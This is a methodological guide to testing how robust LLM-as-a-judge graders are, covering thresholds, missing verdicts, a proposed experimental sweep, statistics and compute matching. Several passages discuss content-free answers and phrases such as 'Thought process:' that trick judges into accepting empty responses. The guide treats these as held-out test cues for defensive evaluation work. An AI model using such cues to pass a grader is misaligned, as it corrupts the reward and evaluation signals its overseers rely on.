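Suppose judge A accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, while judge B accepts 85% and 4%. B has fewer false positives, but perhaps only because it outputs YES less readily. An evaluator can check this by making A stricter. If A answers in one word, the evaluator can read A's probability of YES and raise the threshold for acceptance until A also accepts 85% of correct answers. If A then accepts only 3% of wrong ones, it separates correct answers from wrong ones better than B.

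For a judge that reasons before answering, the share of YES votes among several samples can replace the probability of YES, although five votes allow only five thresholds. The evaluator should set the threshold on one set of questions and report the rates on another, because using the same set for both would make the adjusted judge look slightly too good.

Accuracy alone can fail to show a change in a judge's strictness. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* tested 60 judge configurations, combining ten reasoning models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. Each configuration graded answers to the same 600 difficult questions against a reference. Accuracy stayed between 92.7% and 98.3%, but false positives made up 81.3% of the errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest. These shares are rough because each configuration averaged about 21 errors.

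The same experiment treated a verdict as the correct label wherever at least 90% of the configurations agreed on it. If a cue had misled nearly all of them, the experiment would have counted their mistake as correct. A robustness test should take its labels from people or an exact program, never from the judges under test.

Missing verdicts can look like a gain in robustness. Suppose a judge accepts 60% of content-free answers, and turning on reasoning makes 20% of its outputs reach the length limit before they give a verdict. If the software counts those outputs as NO and nothing else changes, the false positive rate falls to 48%.

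*SLMJury* (2026) found that a ten-token limit left reasoning models no room for a verdict, and it records such outputs as "Undefined" instead of "Incorrect". In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro often used up its whole output allowance on reasoning, so the researchers capped the reasoning separately. Decoding settings can also prevent a usable verdict. Casu and colleagues ran their judges at temperature 0.7 partly because one of them, DiffusionGemma, produced unreadable answers 80% of the time at temperature zero.

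The rule for missing verdicts can also create an apparent gain in accuracy. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate LLMBar answers for up to three rounds. When Qwen3-1.7B debated with the much stronger GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 31.7 points between the first round and the final verdict. However, the software recorded every unreadable first-round verdict as A and did not save the raw outputs. Some of the rise may therefore come from the parser failing to read verdicts in the first round but reading them in later rounds. Checking this would require running the experiment again.

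Bellibatlu and colleagues limited all their judges to 1,024 tokens. A judge that answers in one word doesn't use more tokens when the limit is high, but a model that reasons at length needs far more than 1,024, and *SLMJury* allowed 8,192. The evaluator can calculate the results twice, counting missing verdicts first as YES and then as NO. If the conclusion is the same both times, the missing verdicts don't matter much. Dropping them is riskier because models tend to reason longest on hard questions, so the remaining sample would be too easy.

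### A worked sweep

The following experiment would separate the effects of model size, prompt wording, reasoning and voting in reference-based grading. It uses 800 questions, four model sizes from one family, and three equivalent wordings of the instruction, with reasoning on or off and with one vote or five. A family like Qwen3 would work well because the evaluator can turn thinking on and off without changing the model.

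Each question comes with a reference answer and ten responses:

- one correct answer, worded differently from the reference
- one ordinary wrong answer from a model that attempted the question
- eight content-free answers, four of them held back until the end

The correct answer should be worded differently from the reference answer, because otherwise a judge that only matches text would accept every correct answer. The wrong answers should come from several models of different strength. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, without reference answers, rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. All ten responses answer the same question, so differences in question difficulty can't be mistaken for effects of the response.

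In a well-designed comparison, every judge grades every response under every wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave each item only two of their five wordings. That was enough to measure the average effect of rewording, but it can't show which wording is the most stable, because different items received different pairs of wordings.

The comparison must also use the same sampling settings with and without reasoning. Jayarao and colleagues followed the developer's recommendations, which include a top-p of 0.8 without reasoning and 0.95 with it. Top-p restricts sampling to the most probable tokens that together reach the given probability. A judge that assigns YES a probability of 85% will therefore always output YES at 0.8, but will sometimes output NO at 0.95.

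The evaluator samples five verdicts on each input. Their average gives the one-vote rate and their majority gives the five-vote result, so the two differ only in how the votes are combined. For one wording, the evaluator then samples a second set of five to measure how often the majority changes between identical runs. The total is 1.28 million verdicts, half of them with reasoning.

| Question | Comparison | What stays the same |
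|---|---|---|
| Does a larger model help? | Each size with the next | Wording, reasoning and votes |
| Does reasoning help? | Reasoning on and off | Size, wording and votes |
| Does voting help? | The majority of five with the average single vote | Everything, including the outputs |
| Does the wording matter? | Disagreement between two wordings with disagreement between identical runs | Size, reasoning and votes |
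| Is the judge merely stricter? | The change in true positives with the change in false positives | The two configurations being compared |

These runs include all four combinations of reasoning and voting, two of which were missing from the five-vote test by Zhao and colleagues.

#### Interactions

An average over all the configurations can hide an effect that differs between them. If reasoning lowers the false positive rate by 20 points in the smallest judge and raises it by 20 in the largest, the average effect is zero. The difference between the two effects is called an interaction:

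interaction = (change from reasoning in the larger judge) − (change from reasoning in the smaller judge)

Whether an interaction exists can depend on whether effects are measured as differences or ratios. Suppose reasoning lowers the rate from 40% to 20% in a small judge and from 4% to 2% in a large one. The interaction is −2 − (−20) = 18 percentage points in differences, but there is none in ratios because reasoning halved the rate in both judges. Someone choosing a judge for training rewards needs the rates themselves, while anyone studying whether reasoning works differently in large models should also look at the ratios. Reporting the rate for every combination of judge and reasoning setting is safest, because readers can then calculate both differences and ratios.

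*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) is a good published example of a crossed design. GPT-4.1 judged GPT-4.1 mini's answers against o3-mini's on 500 Arena-Hard prompts, using eight sets of instructions. The eight sets covered every combination of two sets of criteria, two output formats, and a task description that was present or absent. Criteria that put accuracy first lowered GPT-4.1 mini's score by 0.49 points on a 100-point scale, and asking for only a label lowered it by 4.09. Making both changes lowered it by 3.96, compared with the 4.58 expected if the effects added up. That difference of 0.62 points is small relative to the margins of error, which are about 1.5 points on each figure.

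Yorke ran each set of instructions at least twice at temperature zero, and these repeats affected the interpretation of the results more than the interaction did. Between runs of the default instructions, the score moved by about one point, but the outcome (win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2% of prompts. In the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the changes almost cancelled in the score. The accuracy-first criteria changed 26.9% of outcomes, but subtracting the disagreement between identical runs leaves only 6.7 percentage points.

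The choice of baseline matters because two configurations can have very different amounts of noise. Switching from the default to the label-only instructions changed 41.6% of outcomes, while two runs with the label-only instructions differed on only 5.6%. The excess is 20.5 points over the default's noise and 36.0 over the label-only noise. Yorke reports the excess over the average of the two noise levels, 28.2 points. This is sensible because the result should be zero when both configurations give each prompt the same chances of a win, tie or loss.

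Crossing the settings doesn't isolate the effect of each change if one setting combines several. Yorke's label-only format also dropped the instructions to write a reference answer and to look for errors, so the 28.2 points reflect all of these changes together. In the sweep, the prompts should be identical with reasoning on and off, and only the model's own reasoning switch should change.

### How many questions are enough?

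When two configurations judge the same questions, only the questions that exactly one of them gets right help show which is better. McNemar's test counts how many of these each configuration gets right. If the configurations are equally good, the two counts should differ only by chance, as the numbers of heads and tails do in tosses of a fair coin.

Suppose an old and a new configuration judge the same 500 questions. Only the new one is right on 50 of them, and only the old one is right on 25. Accuracy has risen by 5 points, and a difference at least this uneven would arise by chance about 0.5% of the time. If the configurations had judged separate sets of 500 questions and scored 80% and 85%, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) estimates that using separate sets reduces precision by a factor of about √2, which is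 equivalent to discarding half of the questions.

The number of questions needed for a paired comparison is approximately

n = (1.96 · √d + 0.84 · √(d − δ²))² / δ²

Here δ is the change to detect and d is the share of questions on which the two verdicts differ. The constant 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. With δ = 0.05 and d = 0.15, the formula gives about 470 questions.

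| Change to detect | Verdicts that differ | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 15% | 115 |
| 5 points | 15% | 470 |
| 5 points | 30% | 940 |
| 2 points | 15% | 2,940 |

Many published tests are smaller than this. In 36 of the 87 usable results from Bellibatlu and colleagues, the measured effect was too small for the test to detect reliably.

#### Correcting for many comparisons

The sweep allows dozens of comparisons, and some would look significant by chance, so the evaluator should name a few main ones before running it. Six would be reasonable: the three comparisons between neighbouring sizes, the overall effects of reasoning and voting, and the interaction between size and reasoning.

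The Holm correction then sorts the six p-values from smallest to largest. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. The smallest must be below 0.05/6, the next below 0.05/5, and so on until one fails. Detecting a 5-point change at the strictest threshold takes about 720 questions instead of 470, so the sweep has 800.

Detecting an interaction takes more data because an interaction is the difference between two noisy differences. If those two differences are independent, it takes about twice as many questions as detecting a simple change of the same size. With 800 questions, the sweep could reliably detect an interaction of about 7 points but probably not one of 3 or 4, so failing to find small interactions would be very weak evidence that there are none.

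#### Resampling whole questions

McNemar's test compares one verdict with another, so it doesn't fit an average over three wordings or an interaction. The evaluator can use a bootstrap for these instead. A program draws 800 questions at random from the original 800, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result with all the verdicts on each drawn question. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval.

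The program has to draw whole questions because verdicts on the same question tend to be right or wrong together. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's errors on eight answers to one question. By the formula Kohli used for panels of judges, those eight verdicts carry as much information as about 1.7 independent ones (8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53)). Treating the verdicts as independent would make the intervals far too narrow.

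The number of questions also limits what a perfect score can show. If a judge wrongly accepts a share p of inputs, the probability of seeing no errors in n independent inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives

p ≈ 3 / n

A judge that makes no errors on 100 questions could still have a true error rate as high as 3%. After 800 questions without an error, that upper limit falls to about 0.4%. Qwen2.5-72B gave 22,520 error-free verdicts without seeing the question, but these covered only 2,252 questions, with ten strings each, so 0.13% is a safer upper limit than 0.013%.

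#### Showing that two judges are equally robust

A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be large. To show that two judges are about equally good, the evaluator has to choose the largest difference that wouldn't matter and check that the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. Casu and colleagues did this when they compared ordinary judges with diffusion models, which refine a block of text instead of writing one token at a time. They allowed a difference of up to 0.05 in chance-corrected agreement with people. The measured difference was −0.003, with a confidence interval from −0.042 to 0.045, so the two groups narrowly met the test for equivalence.

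#### More than one family

The sweep covers only one model family, so it can't show how judges in general behave, however many questions it uses. Repeating it with other families would help, as long as the analysis counts each family once. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that treating related models as independent would have made their standard errors too small by a factor of 1.37 to 1.63.

It also helps to recompute the result with one family or pair left out at a time. In the study by Casu and colleagues, repeat agreement was on average 4.9 points higher for diffusion judges than for the ordinary judges matched with them. Without the pair that included Claude Haiku 4.5, the lead fell to 0.9 points and its interval included zero, so most of the original lead came from that one unusually inconsistent judge.

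### Held-out cues and worst cases

Researchers often choose test cues that have already fooled some model, which can make other models look more robust than they are. Suppose there are 1,000 possible content-free answers, and judges A and B each accept 50, chosen independently. If researchers collect ten answers that fool A and test both judges on them, A will accept all ten and B will probably accept one or none. B will look far more robust, although it has as many weaknesses as A.

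Real lists are less extreme because many strings fool several judges. Still, the openers on Zhao and colleagues' list may have made Qwen2.5-72B look somewhat weaker than it is in this way.

Once strings that fool a judge are published, developers may include them in training data, deliberately or by accident, and a newer judge may then reject those strings without rejecting similar ones. Zhao and colleagues searched for phrases close in meaning to their original strings and found that GPT-4o accepted "mental process" on 16.1% of GSM8K questions, compared with 21.1% for the original phrase, "Thought process:". If a judge had learned to reject only the original phrase, a test using that phrase alone would miss the remaining weakness.

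For this reason the sweep holds back four of its eight content-free answers. The evaluator should write the whole list before running any judge, drawing on several sources, and split it by type so that similar strings stay in the same half. If "Thought process:" is in the open half, for example, "mental process" is too similar to be held out. The open half could contain punctuation and openers, and the held-out half could contain restatements of the question and sentences that break off before the answer. The evaluator uses the held-out strings once, after choosing a configuration. If they influence the choice, the next test needs new ones.

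Researchers can also search for cues that work on one particular judge. Gupta and Joshi's survey shows that cues fitted this way give higher rates than a fixed list. These rates are useful as a warning, but they should go in a separate column from fixed-list rates. If researchers run such a search on one judge, they should run an equally thorough one on the others.

A comparison should report the worst case alongside average rates. Zhou and colleagues found that length, answer order and attractive formatting remained a problem for both types of judge they tested, and that scoring judges were particularly vulnerable to cues about gender and race. An average over all 12 cues would hide both findings.

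The highest of several noisy measured rates is usually higher than the true worst-case rate. If a judge's true rate is 1% for each of eight strings, the highest rate measured on 800 questions will average about 1.5%. The evaluator can avoid this bias by finding the worst string on half of the questions and measuring its rate on the other half.

A judge's error rate can vary as much between questions as between cues. One verifier in Gupta and Joshi's survey wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines a few human labels with many judge verdicts to estimate how often a model fails. Its method models the judge's true and false positive rates. Allowing these rates to differ between answers grouped by the judge's confidence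 reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best competing method. In the sweep, a breakdown by difficulty would also show whether a larger judge is better on all questions or only on those the small one can't follow.

### Equal settings and equal computation

Changing one setting at a time shows what that setting does, but not which judge to use, because the configurations need very different amounts of computation. For an ordinary model, computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens it reads and writes. The next table assumes a prompt of 400 tokens and 1,000 tokens of reasoning per vote. With five votes, the model reads the prompt only once.

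| Judge configuration | Tokens per input | Billions of parameters × thousands of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 32B, no reasoning, one vote | 401 | 12.8 |
| 14B, reasoning, one vote | 1,400 | 19.6 |
| 4B, reasoning, five votes | 5,400 | 21.6 |
| 32B, reasoning, one vote | 1,400 | 44.8 |

Five votes from the 4B judge take almost four times as much computation as one, so a small improvement over a single vote is a weak argument for voting. A single vote from the 14B judge is a better comparison because it takes slightly less computation than the five votes. If it is also more robust, the evaluator should use the larger model instead of voting. Prices and waiting times don't follow computation exactly, since providers usually charge more for output than for input, so a report should also give the token counts.

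*Sample More, Reflect Less* compared several ways of improving the answers of models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. At equal token use, none did better than sampling repeatedly and keeping the most common answer. Methods that had the model assess or rewrite its own output did worse than this baseline in all twelve comparisons. The models were answering questions instead of judging, but a judge that gets an extra round of reflection should also be compared with repeated sampling that uses the same number of tokens.

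The ranking can also depend on the token limit. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) found that the order of models changed with the number of tokens they could generate, and recommends reporting rankings at several limits. The sweep can provide these with almost no extra computation. As long as the prompt doesn't mention the limit, the evaluator can run the judges once with a high limit and then check which verdicts would have fit within a lower one.

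At 1,000 tokens each, the 640,000 reasoned verdicts total 640 million tokens, and some models write several times as much. An evaluator who can't afford that could collect five votes under only one wording. For direct verdicts, the probability of YES from a single pass can replace sampling. Using fewer questions would also save money, but it would weaken every comparison.

### A reporting checklist

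Hosted models add one more item to record. When the contest study's researchers requested "deepseek-reasoner", the provider's name for the model it actually ran was "deepseek-v4-flash". A report on a judge's robustness should include:

- the model version that the provider actually ran, the dates, the full prompts and the sampling settings
- true and false positive rates for every configuration, with the number of questions
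- the rate for each cue, with the worst cue and the held-out cues shown separately
- the token limit, the share of missing or refused verdicts, and the rule for counting them
- disagreement between identical runs of each configuration
- the effects of reasoning, voting and wording at each model size
- the comparisons planned in advance, the correction for multiple tests, and intervals based on whole questions
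- tokens and computation per verdict
- the raw outputs
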